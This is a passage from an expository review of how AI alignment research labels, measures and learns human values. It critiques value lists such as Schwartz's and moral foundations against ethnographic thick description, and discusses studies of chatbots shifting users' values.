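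| Weight on kin | Weight on God | Predicted chance that Meera picks K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 12% |

Collecting a million more pairs of the same kind would not help choose between these rows. Training methods often penalise large weights, which would favour the even split and so predict 50% for both Meera and Paulo. A real reward model is also influenced by its earlier training on text, so its predictions might be better or worse than that.

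A comparison that separates kin from God would help, and asking a model for diverse answers makes such a comparison more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A sentence from Meera explaining her choice would also help. Removing the label "traditional" makes it possible for a model to learn the difference, but the evidence has to come from the answers raters see and what they say about them.

### Adding ten values to the raters' explanations

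Researchers can add value labels to a dataset that was collected without them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *VISA*, using comparisons from Community Alignment and the raters' explanations. They had a language model score the chosen and rejected answers from −1 to +1 on each of the ten Schwartz values, and told it to treat the explanation as the truth about the choice. If a rater had written that she preferred an answer because it was safer, that answer had to score high on security.

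This handles Meera and Paulo better than a single scale would. Obedience to parents falls under conformity and respect for religious ideas under tradition, so the model could give K and G different scores. But the woman who fasts because God commands it and the unbelieving neighbour who fasts because his grandparents did would both score high on tradition, so the longer list still merges some different reasons.

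Chen and colleagues then cleaned the data. Raters had chosen one answer out of four, so the same chosen answer appeared in several pairs, sometimes with quite different value scores. The researchers discarded the 15% of samples whose scores varied most, because they judged those samples' values to be indistinct or too dependent on context. They also dropped pairs in which both answers had nearly the same ten scores, which left 45,442 training samples.

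Both steps are reasonable for getting a clean training signal, but they are also likely to remove the cases that fit the list worst. When a rater clearly prefers one of two answers that don't clearly differ on any of the ten values, she may have cared about style, or about something Schwartz's list doesn't cover. Someone testing the list would start with those pairs.

Chen and colleagues used the remaining data to train a small model to rewrite answers to match a target set of scores on ten values, while keeping the facts the same. Its rewrites came about as close to the target as GPT-4o's did with a simple instruction, and they preserved more of the original content. The researchers can therefore change an answer's value scores quite reliably, as measured by their own scoring model.

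Chen and colleagues also borrowed from the survey that preceded Community Alignment. To test whether training on mathematics, medicine or law changes a model's values, they gave models the same 60 requests and had GPT-4o compare the replies with the survey's default answers on the four original dimensions. The scores shifted, which they call "value drift". Zhang and colleagues had used the dimensions as a minimum that any dataset should be able to teach, but Chen and colleagues use them as a general measure of what a model values. A model that stopped mentioning God and began to stress duty to parents could change a good deal for its users without its score moving between traditional and secular-rational.

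## Labelling values from a fixed list, and building the list from people's own words

Chen and colleagues used a language model to label which answers in Community Alignment expressed which of Schwartz's ten values. Researchers now use models this way on many kinds of text, because labelling thousands of answers by hand takes too long. The results depend on how consistently the model applies the list and on what happens to text that doesn't fit it. Other researchers start without a list and build their categories from people's answers to open questions.

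### The same stories in fourteen languages

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people to say in their own words what a story teaches. They took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country (including Egypt, Japan, Hungary and Brazil), and used software to translate each summary into the languages of all 14 countries. For each of the 196 texts, three people from the country matching its language wrote a one-sentence moral, 588 in total. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote a moral for each text.

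The morals people wrote varied more than the models' did. For a Dutch detective story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of its 14 morals. A Czech reader of the same story wrote "Even an old hand can make a mistake," and a Korean reader wrote "Sometimes not knowing is a remedy." Human morals for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of about 0.42, compared with 0.57 for Gemini's and 0.68 for GPT-4o's, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

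To see which values the morals expressed, Wu and Piper gave a labelling model short definitions of Schwartz's ten values and had it answer yes or no for each one. They did this once with GPT-4o as the labeller and once with Gemini. The table combines the morals that the two models produced and shows how often each labeller found a value in them.

| Value | Human morals, GPT-4o labelling | Human morals, Gemini labelling | Model morals, GPT-4o labelling | Model morals, Gemini labelling |
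|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 17% | 65% | 34% | 72% |
| Self-direction | 16% | 42% | 38% | 63% |
| Benevolence | 13% | 29% | 30% | 40% |
| Tradition | 1% | 11% | 2% | 5% |
| Power | 3% | 7% | 1% | 3% |
| None of the ten | 36% | 5% | 3% | under 1% |

The two labellers gave the same answer 85.3% of the time, but most of the answers were "no". GPT-4o said yes only about 11% of the time, so a labeller that always said no would have agreed with it about 89% of the time. On security, the two labellers must have disagreed about at least 48% of the human morals. But they ranked the values similarly from most to least common, and Wu and Piper use the labels only to compare groups of morals.

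Even those comparisons can depend on the labeller. Gemini applied the tradition label about twice as often to people's morals as to the models', but GPT-4o applied it slightly less often to people's morals than to the models'.

Both labellers found that human morals were much more likely than the models' morals to fit none of the ten values. Wu and Piper suggest that models state common values more explicitly than people do. Their instructions probably contributed, because Wu and Piper told the models to write morals that reflect "important and widely accepted" values but asked people only for the story's central lesson. Many of the models' morals also have two clauses, which leaves room for more values. Wu and Piper had also replaced about 12% of the human morals because those morals looked too much like a model's work. They checked that this didn't change their results on similarity but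 report no such check for the value labels.

The human morals that fit none of Schwartz's values may not show that his list is missing any. One Dutch reader concluded from the Korean story that "Fate always finds you." This is a belief about how the world works, whereas Schwartz defines values as goals. To find out whether the list is incomplete, someone would have to read the unlabelled morals and separate such beliefs from goals the list doesn't cover.

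In a second survey, people from the same countries read five of the stories and chose between pairs of morals. They preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, even those written by people from their own country. A chatbot trained on these choices would therefore probably learn to write morals that vary less between languages.

### Sorting what was unique to one setting

Researchers can also look for what is particular to each culture before they apply a list. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) did this in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, using models that take images as well as text. They showed the models images of the same person in different settings, such as a church, a mosque and a Shinto shrine, and asked the models to list the person's values. The answers are evidence of the models' assumptions about people, not of people's actual values, but researchers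 could sort people's own answers in the same way.

Howard and colleagues discarded every value that a model had listed for more than one setting in a set, then had GPT-5.4 assign each remaining value to one of six moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty.

For one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, this produced relatively high shares of loyalty and sanctity for both the Hindu temple and the Shinto shrine. But the first step was designed to find differences between the two settings, and had removed every value they shared within a set. The second step then discarded many of those differences by putting the remaining values under the same two headings.

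GPT-5.4 could answer "None" only if the phrase was not a moral, ethical or political value, so it had no way to record a value that fit none of the six foundations. It also received each phrase on its own, which meant "purity" would get the same label whether a model had listed it for a church or a shrine.

To check the labels, the three authors each sorted 50 of the phrases without seeing GPT-5.4's answers. Their agreement was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding GPT-5.4 as a fourth rater raised it to 0.49. On a larger sample of 13,848 phrases, GPT-5.4's agreement with the majority vote of three other models was 0.70. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the samples differ. Models may well share misreadings that people don't, and a vote among models would not detect these.

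Howard and colleagues attribute the moderate human agreement to the difficulty of sorting short phrases without context. They also point out that individual mistakes tend to cancel out because they compare averages over many phrases, and that a mistake affecting every setting equally doesn't change the order. But a mistake that mostly affects phrases from one setting would change the order, and such mistakes are to be expected if the list fits some cultures better than others.

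Howard and colleagues tested the six-part scheme more severely by comparing the models' answers with surveys. Three models voted on which foundation, if any, each of 239 World Values Survey questions measures, and the vote assigned 88 of them to a foundation. The version of the theory used here splits fairness into equality and proportionality and leaves out liberty. Howard and colleagues then checked whether countries that scored high on a foundation by these questions also scored high on a questionnaire designed to measure it. Across 15 countries, the correlation was 0.90 for authority, 0.88 for sanctity and 0.84 for loyalty, but −0.18 for proportionality, −0.29 for equality and −0.48 for care.

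The questions assigned to care included whether beating a child or the death penalty can be justified, and whether protecting the environment should come before jobs. Each assignment looks reasonable. The three models had agreed well (0.70), and the authors had also agreed well on a sample of 40 questions (0.65). Yet the resulting scores for care ranked countries in roughly the opposite order from the questionnaire. Howard and colleagues rightly dropped care, equality and proportionality from the survey comparison. Most labelling studies have no second measure, so they would not discover such a problem.

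### Which values models confuse

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested how well models recognise Schwartz's values in ordinary language. They collected 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value, and asked 21 models to rank the three values that best fitted each text. Excluding one model that often gave unusable answers, the remaining 20 ranked the correct value first 68.3% of the time and included it in their top three 89.2% of the time.

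About half of the mistakes confused neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, and many went mostly in one direction. The models mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5% of cases, but benevolence for universalism in only 2.9%. They mistook tradition for conformity in 13.7% of cases and conformity for tradition in 2.3%. In the texts that at least half of the models got wrong in the same way, the researchers found that models had reduced concern for everyone to kindness towards particular people, and inherited practice to obedience. For example, if a man fasts because his grandparents did, a model might label him a conformist.

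Mistakes that run mostly in one direction distort comparisons between groups. The models correctly labelled only about 60% of the texts expressing tradition, though they rarely applied that label to other texts. If half of the texts from one town and a tenth of those from another expressed tradition, models with these error rates would label about 31% and 7% as tradition, shrinking a real gap of 40 percentage points to 24. Across all 1,000 texts, the models' labels overstated openness to change by about five percentage points and understated conservation by three.

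Some of this confusion reflects real overlap between the values. Two people labelled each text, and they chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. But the main confusions also appeared in the 611 texts where both people had chosen the reference label, so unclear texts don't explain all of them. The instructions may be part of the cause, because the models got a Russian prompt that gave only the English names of the ten values, while the people had definitions and examples.

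The texts were probably easier to label than most. Chetvergov and colleagues started with texts that one model had labelled and had a second model relabel 43,165 of them. The second model could also answer that a text expressed none of the values, and did so about 19% of the time. The two models agreed on about a third of the texts, and the researchers chose the final 1,000 from those, preferring the highest scores. This is a sensible way to test recognition of clear examples, but, like the cleaning by Chen and colleagues, it probably removed the texts that fit the list worst.

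### A moral dictionary in translation

Instead of asking a model for labels, some researchers count words, as Alfano and colleagues did with their dictionary of seven morals. To do this in other languages, they usually have to translate the dictionary. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied whether models reason differently about moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They used an English dictionary that scores each word for how strongly it signals each moral foundation except liberty.

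A translation model put the words into the other five languages and then back into English, and native speakers checked the doubtful ones. Farid and colleagues measured how close in meaning the returned English words were to the originals, where 1 is identical:

| Language | Similarity after the round trip |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.81 |
| Russian | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.76 |
| Chinese | 0.74 |
| Arabic | 0.68 |

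These scores measure how well English words keep their wording when translated into another language and back. They don't measure whether the five categories suit Arabic or Hindi, or whether the translated words signal the same moral concerns. "Immoral" could be translated as *bu daode* and then back as "immoral", with a perfect score, even though the two words cover different behaviour. The dictionary would also omit any Hindi word for a moral concern that no English entry covers, and the omission would not lower the score.

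Hindi had the highest similarity score, yet when the researchers applied the dictionary to a model's reasoning, the moral signals were consistently weaker in Hindi than in English. In a separate analysis, another model identified ethical theories in the same reasoning, and duty was the leading idea only in Hindi. The Hindi reasoning may have contained less moral language, or it may have expressed duty in words that the translated dictionary lacks. Hindi speakers could help settle this by marking the moral words in a sample of the reasoning.

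### What the Tsimane said a good life needs

In *Status determinants, social incongruity and economic transition*, Schultz (2019) started from open answers to learn what the Tsimane think a good life requires, and whether those closer to the market economy see it differently. The Tsimane's answers to an earlier personality questionnaire had not shown the expected five factors. Before the study, Schultz spent a year doing fieldwork in the two communities he compared, one about two hours from the nearest market town and the other about two days away.

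He first asked 32 adults to list all the people, items and activities that a person needs to live a good life in their community. If someone named fewer than about 20, he asked for more. Tsimane translators then helped him merge similar answers, which left 292.

The usual next step is to have people sort the items into piles of things that belong together. Many of the Tsimane could not read, so Schultz tried this with uncaptioned pictures. People didn't follow the task in a trial, and he dropped it, though it was the only step in which the respondents themselves would have drawn the categories.

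For the final step, he chose 37 items from the lists, including some that few people had mentioned, and added a hunting charm that nobody had listed but that he had often heard people discuss. A new group of 69 adults rated from 1 to 5 how much someone needs each of the 38 items. In a trial, people had tended to rate everything highly, so he reversed the scale for half of the questions.

How often people listed an item was a poor guide to how highly others rated it:

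| Item | Rank by how often people listed it | Group rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and cropland | 1 | 4.90 |
| Market supplies and tools | 2 | 4.88 |
| Weaving cotton bags | 6 | 4.59 |
| Caring for children | 15 | 4.95 |
| Clean water | 18 | 4.94 |
| Family | 23 | 4.90 |
| Listening to flute music | 132 | 4.45 |

"Crops" came first partly because of how Schultz merged items. He combined rice and every other crop into one item and added up all the mentions, but kept "family", "visits between family" and "family helps one another" as three items. If he had merged the family items and left the crops separate, the list would have emphasized relatives more and farming less. Either choice is defensible, but a reader who saw only the finished list would not know that he had made a choice.

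The wording of the question also mattered. Victoria Reyes-García and her colleagues had earlier asked Tsimane people about "a good Tsimane' lifestyle", and found that visiting relatives and spending time with close family mattered most. When Schultz tried that phrase, people often took it to mean an outdated way of life, which one person described as life "in the time of the grandparents". He asked about life in the community instead, and visits between family members ranked ninth. The two studies differed in other ways too, but developers who ask people to list the values of "their culture" should expect some of them to describe the values of an earlier generation.

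Schultz then used a kind of factor analysis, applied to people instead of questions, to find groups who gave similar ratings. This method calculates a shared set of ratings, giving more weight to people who agree with the rest of the group. Most people agreed closely and tended to rate things from the market above their traditional alternatives. But in a weaker second pattern, people who were poorer or less involved in the market economy tended to rate the two more equally. A single list of "Tsimane values" based on the shared ratings would therefore have understated what these people cared about.

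The result is still not a list of values in Schwartz's sense. Clean water and market tools are things people need. The 20 highest-rated items all averaged between 4.5 and 5, so the ratings are little help in working out which items people would give up to get others. Someone also has to interpret "visits between family" to get a value from it, perhaps benevolence or tradition. Open listing let the Tsimane decide what to mention, but Schultz explains such items with an outsider's category, "relational wealth", a term from the research on inequality.

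### A list made from models' words

Merging thousands of open answers by hand would be slow, so researchers have tried to automate this. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted the method of the dictionary studies of human values. They wanted a list that describes language models better than Schwartz's does, so they took the words for it from text that language models had written.

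One model broke the text into short statements that reveal values, and another named those values. For example, the second model might infer honesty and altruism from a statement about handing money found in the street to a police officer. When two names were close in meaning, the researchers kept the more common one. They then scored 33 language models on every remaining value. Each model answered under 21 instructions that steered it towards particular values, which gave 693 sets of scores. A method similar to factor analysis then grouped the values into five broad factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

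Ye and colleagues tested their five factors against Schwartz's values. The five factors fitted new measurements of models' values better, gave scores that better predicted the safety of a model's answers, and were more useful for aligning a model with human values.

The safety result is the most useful, because a developer can act on a prediction whatever the categories are called. The better fit is less surprising, because Ye and colleagues built their system from the same kind of measurements, whereas Schwartz designed his for people. These results don't count against Schwartz's values as a description of human beings, and the five factors are not evidence about any human culture.

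The method could instead start from people's own writing, which would avoid some problems of a fixed questionnaire. But the model that names the values can only use names it has learned. If it labelled both "family helps one another" and the Navajo man's "you can do it again some day" as "reciprocity", it would settle a question on which the two ethnographers of the Navajo disagreed. Keeping the more common of two similar names also favours the names the model produces most often, so a familiar English term is likely to replace a rare local one.

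Other researchers can at least question the merging behind Schultz's list, because he published the data. A team with different translators could merge the Tsimane answers again, or repeat the sorting task with real objects instead of pictures, and see whether they get the same categories. An automated list could be tested similarly by having a different model name the values, and by starting once from the original language and once from an English translation. If the list changed a great deal, it would reflect the model or the translation more than the people who wrote the answers.

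## What carries over from "art" and "dance" to AI value learning, and what does not

Tsimane people listed visits between family members among the things a good life needs, but a list can't show whether the visits are a pleasure or a duty. Anthropologists would call such an entry a thin description because it records what people do but not what they mean by it, which a thick description would include.

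The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle explained the difference between thin and thick description with the example of a wink. A thin description includes only the movement: someone's eyelid closed quickly and opened again. That would be equally true of a twitch, a wink to a friend or a parody of somebody else's wink, so an observer has to know the situation to tell which it was. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz used Ryle's idea to explain what fieldwork is for.

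Schmer-Galunder (2026) retells Geertz's best-known example, the Balinese cockfight, in *Culture in the Code*. Two owners may each stake a large part of a year's income at even odds, even when one bird is visibly weaker. The men are mainly supporting their allies and defending their standing, which is why they accept a bet that looks foolish.

### Three assumptions about values

Schmer-Galunder of the University of Florida argues that research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, relies mostly on thin description and makes three assumptions.

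The first is that researchers can infer values from behaviour and express them as numbers. She objects that some goods have no common scale. Nobody can replace a treasured friend with another person who does the same things. A reward model does put every answer on one scale, but the scale only indicates which answer a person is likely to pick. People often have to pick between very different goods, as when someone turns down a better job to stay near a friend. Her other objection, which comes from Geertz, is that an act doesn't show its own significance. This applies more directly, because when the imagined participant in India picks the deferential answer about her mother, the survey scores it 0 whatever her reason.

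The second assumption is that the numbers capture what matters. She cites Norman Campbell, who held that real measurement requires things that add up, as lengths do. Love and justice don't add up, but temperature is useful to measure even though combining two cups of water at 20 degrees doesn't produce water at 40. Her example of German foresters, who measured timber correctly but ignored what it depended on, is more persuasive. In the eighteenth century, they began to plant timber trees at regular intervals and clear away the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and the damage to the forest became visible only after several generations.

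The third assumption is that a well-defined value makes a good target. Schmer-Galunder answers that many values have a right amount, and that courage, for example, does not mean taking the greatest possible risks. This is a good objection to tuning a model towards one pole of a scale, as Zhang and colleagues did, because their judge preferred the more traditional of two answers however traditional the other already was. It is a weaker objection to an ordinary reward model, which can give its highest score to a moderately brave answer. Yao and colleagues' proposal to aim for a set of target scores also leaves room for a right amount.

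As an alternative, she adopts the phrase "thick alignment" from Alondra Nelson, a scholar of science and technology who once led the White House science office. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* reports that Nelson wants researchers to study the contexts in which people use AI, including incentives and power, and wants the people affected to take part in decisions. Nelson's team consulted such people for a year before publishing the US government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

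That is a model for writing policy, and it gives a developer little guidance on handling a million comparisons. Schmer-Galunder acknowledges that one to three years of fieldwork would be impractical here, and she offers "not a roadmap but a reorientation". She also grants that anthropologists built many of their concepts in the service of colonial governments and imposed outside categories on the people they studied.

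*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is more specific about what could replace plain preferences, which come without reasons. In one method it recommends, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. An answer counts as a value only if it guides the choice and is not merely a means to something else. These criteria are meant to filter out political slogans and keep considerations such as being supportive.

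The filter is also an outsider category, although it restricts only the form a value can take, not its content. If the participant in India prefers deference because it works with her mother, the interviewer might reject her reason because it treats deference as only a means to an end. Edelman and colleagues describe such models of value as still mostly theoretical.

### What alignment papers say about values

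Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how alignment researchers use the word "values". They started from four influential papers on training models with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 that were about value alignment. They found that 79% of the 94 neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences in place of values. They classified 66% of the papers as thin and 3% as thick.

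The last two figures are less reliable, because the two researchers who read each paper agreed only 52.8% of the time on whether it was thin or thick. The text gives an overall agreement of about 85%, but the figures listed for the separate questions average about 70%. Thin and thick are themselves categories that the researchers brought to the papers, and the researchers had as much trouble applying them as others have had with lists of values. The figure for preferences is more reliable, but the choice of papers probably raised it, since all four starting papers are about training models on people's preferences.

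Still, if most of these papers don't describe values, few can be sorting people's choices under a list like Schwartz's. Many rely on Anthropic's "helpful, honest and harmless", but that describes how a model should behave, not what people value. So the ethnographers' complaint about ill-fitting categories applies to only part of alignment research, and much of the rest has no account of what a choice expresses.

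Smart and colleagues also object that Schwartz's theory ultimately recognises only one kind of value, because people settle conflicts between values by ranking them. That doesn't follow, since someone who ranks her family above her work still cares about both.

### Why some researchers chose Schwartz's list

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), from the group behind *ValueCompass*, gave the most explicit defence of using the list. The researchers reviewed 411 papers and needed one set of terms to compare them, since the papers often used different words for the same value, such as "capability" and "competence". They preferred Schwartz's theory to Moral Foundations Theory and others because they considered it universal across cultures and countries, it applies to individuals as well as groups, and language-model researchers already accepted it.

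The first reason depends on the quality of the surveys, which cover many countries but few people with little schooling. The third matters because without shared terms nobody could combine the results of 411 papers. A fixed list also shows what is missing. By sorting the papers, Shen and colleagues could see that none had examined loyalty or protecting the environment. A list built only from what the papers discussed would not have revealed those gaps.

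*Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) defends a fixed taxonomy of culture on similar grounds. Its nine categories are meant to keep a test from being mostly about etiquette, for example, and to let other researchers audit and repeat the work.

But Shen and colleagues had to add two types to Schwartz's list for their review, usability and human-likeness, to cover what people want from AI tools. They also had to fit the papers' terms into the categories, sometimes with odd results. For example, "Politeness / Morality / Worthiness / Harmfulness" became a single entry under conformity. If an American student called stealing immoral and swearing merely rude, both judgements would fall under that entry.

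### Where the comparison holds

All three ways in which "dance" can misfit also occur with values, but they are harder to see. An ethnographer at an Ambonwari festival can see how little of what happens that night the word "dance" covers. Researchers can't observe values directly, so their evidence has to come from people's choices and explanations.

If a list of values separates things that people treat as one, their ratings of those things should rise and fall together, even where the list treats them as opposites. Someone who sees deference as good sense should like both the deferential answer about the mother and the problem-solving one. The chatbot survey couldn't have shown this within a single request, because participants could pick only one answer, so picking deference automatically counted against problem-solving. PRISM's participants rated each answer separately, and a survey built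 that way could show whether the two are opposites for a given group.

Merging, by contrast, shows up when two people with the same score choose differently in a case that separates the merged parts, as in the example of kin and God. Translation can also hide merging. *Language Unalignability* (2026) argues that some concepts have no faithful counterpart in another language, and proposes a way to find them from how a language model represents their use. The result depends on the model, so two models may yield different sets of concepts. The method is therefore more useful for deciding which words to ask speakers about than for settling what those words mean.

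Taking one culture's typical case as the standard is the hardest fault to detect because the ratings can still look orderly, as they would have in Shenyang if the researchers had used only one of the purity stories. Smart and colleagues suggest thinking of a value as a category whose instances vary widely with circumstances. A developer who accepts this would have to collect examples of each value from every group before writing the questions, which is much more work than translating one set of examples.

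### Patterns that nobody has to think about

The comparison with art is less convincing when critics object that a value dimension is not anybody's own idea. English speakers say "a big red ball" and almost never "a red big ball", and most of them couldn't state the rule. A linguist who states it is describing what speakers do, and the description would be true even if no speaker had the concept of adjective order. The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions are a similar claim, about which survey answers go together. To refute it, a critic has to show that the answers don't go together, as Gurven and colleagues did for the five personality factors among the Tsimane. Showing that people lack the concept isn't enough, since a pattern can exist without it, just as Lopes argues that people can make art without having the concept of art.

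This defence works for the World Values Survey, but AI researchers use the dimensions differently. GPT-4o labelled texts from a definition instead of calculating anyone's position from survey answers, so it used "traditional" as a concept, with whatever associations the word has in its training data. When Nie and colleagues reworded their statements about conformity, the models' verdicts changed direction, which shows how much such associations can matter. Evidence that a pattern exists in survey answers doesn't show that a model will identify the same pattern from its name.

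### Training without named values

Unlike an ethnographer, who can hardly describe an event without choosing words for it, a developer can train a reward model without naming any values. But Edelman and colleagues argue that she still needs a theory of what values are to choose which of the endless possible pairs of answers to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, she might ask about keeping promises under pressure, but she has to understand integrity to know that this is a good question.

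They overstate the point, because a developer can take a random sample of the requests users actually send without any theory of values. Some of those requests will involve integrity. But rare conflicts will hardly appear in her sample, and the answers will still differ only in ways that the model tends to produce. So even though she hasn't imposed a list of values, the values her data covers still depend on what users usually ask and how the model usually answers.

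### Predicting a choice and understanding it

In the kula, an exchange between islands off eastern New Guinea, shell necklaces travel clockwise and shell armbands anticlockwise. An observer who knows this can predict which ornament a man will pass to which neighbour, but may still not know why islanders make long sea voyages for ornaments they seldom wear. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) cites Bronisław Malinowski's study of the kula as a classic thick description, because he explained what the exchange meant to the people in it.

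A reward model is in the same position as the observer before she has read Malinowski. That may be enough if a developer only wants to predict which answer a rater will choose, and a critic who says the model doesn't understand the rater is judging it against a different goal. The size of the group being studied is another reason to accept thin evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) notes that anthropologists have used thick description for small groups, while researchers studying whole societies have relied on thinner evidence such as surveys. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) argues for more thick evaluations but accepts that thin ones are useful too.

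The two aims partly overlap, though. Geertz reported that a Balinese man almost never bet against a bird from his own kin group. Someone who predicted bets from the birds' condition alone would often be wrong, and would do better after learning why the men were betting. A forecaster can therefore learn from fieldwork which facts to record.

Besides predicting users' choices, a chatbot has to give them advice they can act on. If a user asks for help with her mother and thinks deference is tactically wise, she needs advice on tactics. A model could correctly predict that she would pick the "traditional" answer from a list of four and still give her a useless lecture on gratitude.

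### People who are not among the raters

Ethnographers wrote about Tongans, the Baule and the Ambonwari because they had gone to live with them, but AI developers seldom consult such people. Community Alignment's raters came from only five countries, and PRISM's participants all wrote in English.

Most alignment papers give even less information about whose values they use. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the 94 papers they reviewed named no particular group of people, and only 29 gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100. In an unusually frank account from that sample, the OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions wrote that they had aligned it to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

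Preference data, then, leave out most of the peoples in the classic cases. The data contain no choices by Ambonwari raters, so none have been mislabeled. A better list of values would not help these peoples unless someone also asked them what they prefer. Misdescription is more pressing in places like India, where raters take part and researchers label their choices.

Leaving people out of preference data can still lead to misdescribing them later. An ethnographer who has never been to Tonga can decline to write about it, but if someone in Tonga asks a chatbot how to refuse a chief's request, the chatbot will answer anyway, based on what people elsewhere preferred.

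### Whether models spread their categories

Scholars' categories have also had practical effects. The Alaska State Arts Council, for example, could fund carvings but not kayaks. But officials have to apply such a category, whereas a model applies its categories in every conversation. Schmer-Galunder gives an early example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train image-recognition systems. Its 2,833 categories of people came from WordNet, the English vocabulary database that Alfano and colleagues also used. The researcher Kate Crawford found that the labels on a photograph of a young man drinking beer included "alcoholic" and "boozer".

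People who use a model might also begin to think in its categories, as Japanese artists came to think in terms of *bijutsu*. If that happened, a badly fitting list of categories would gradually seem to fit better. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, mentions that AI agents may shape how human values develop. There is little direct evidence that models have changed the categories people think in. The closest studies are about what people write and how they rank or judge things.

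In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 people in India and the United States each wrote four short texts in English, and about half saw a model's suggestions as they typed. When the topic was a favourite festival, the model always suggested Christmas first. Indian and American texts were more alike with suggestions (average similarity was 0.54, compared with 0.48 without), and Indian writing moved towards American writing more than the reverse. One Indian participant without suggestions described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi and light earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

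That second description is true but thin, like an ethnographer's note that people danced. But it doesn't show that the writer had begun to think differently about Diwali. The model supplied about half the text of the Indian essays, so they were bound to become more alike. Indian participants were about as likely to write about Christmas with the suggestions (5 of 36) as without them (3 of 24).

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether talking with a chatbot changes the values people hold. They asked 200 American adults to write advice about real dilemmas and to fill in Schwartz's questionnaire after each one. For the second dilemma, some participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the others read a fixed AI-written text. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any value. Even so, those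 who talked with them then gave more weight to personal values such as achievement and power, by 0.31 to 0.43 points relative to the others. By the next dilemma, which everyone considered without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

A chatbot that tried to persuade people produced a longer-lasting change. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone gave a high rating and for strictness when someone gave a low one. The average high rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later, while the average low rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7. Neutral conversations produced no change. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, but the researchers report that a further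 analysis ruled this out as the explanation.

Both experiments measured changes on scales that the researchers had fixed beforehand. A person could give more weight to achievement, or judge nepotism less harshly, and still sort values into the same categories. Schwartz's questionnaire would not show whether a conversation had changed what someone counts as achievement.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, describe how small effects might build up. Models tend to use common ways of writing and reasoning, their users pick these up, and the resulting text trains later models. The paper cites evidence that writing on Reddit and in scientific journals has already become less varied. Its evidence on perspectives is mostly about what models write, with less on whether users adopt those perspectives.

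Preference learning could create a feedback loop of its own. People who see many chatbot answers that present obedience and good sense as alternatives may come to see the two that way themselves. If they later work as raters, they would then choose more consistently, and a developer could mistake that consistency for proof that the scale had been right from the start.

Researchers could test this with the lists of *bu daode* behaviour, which Chinese participants wrote before ChatGPT existed. They could ask similar people for new lists, then compare the lists of frequent and infrequent users of chatbots trained mainly on English text. If only the frequent users had begun to list killing and stealing ahead of littering and spitting, that would suggest the English category was spreading. People who choose such chatbots may already read more English, though, so the best version of the study would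 assign the chatbots at random and collect lists before and after several months of use.
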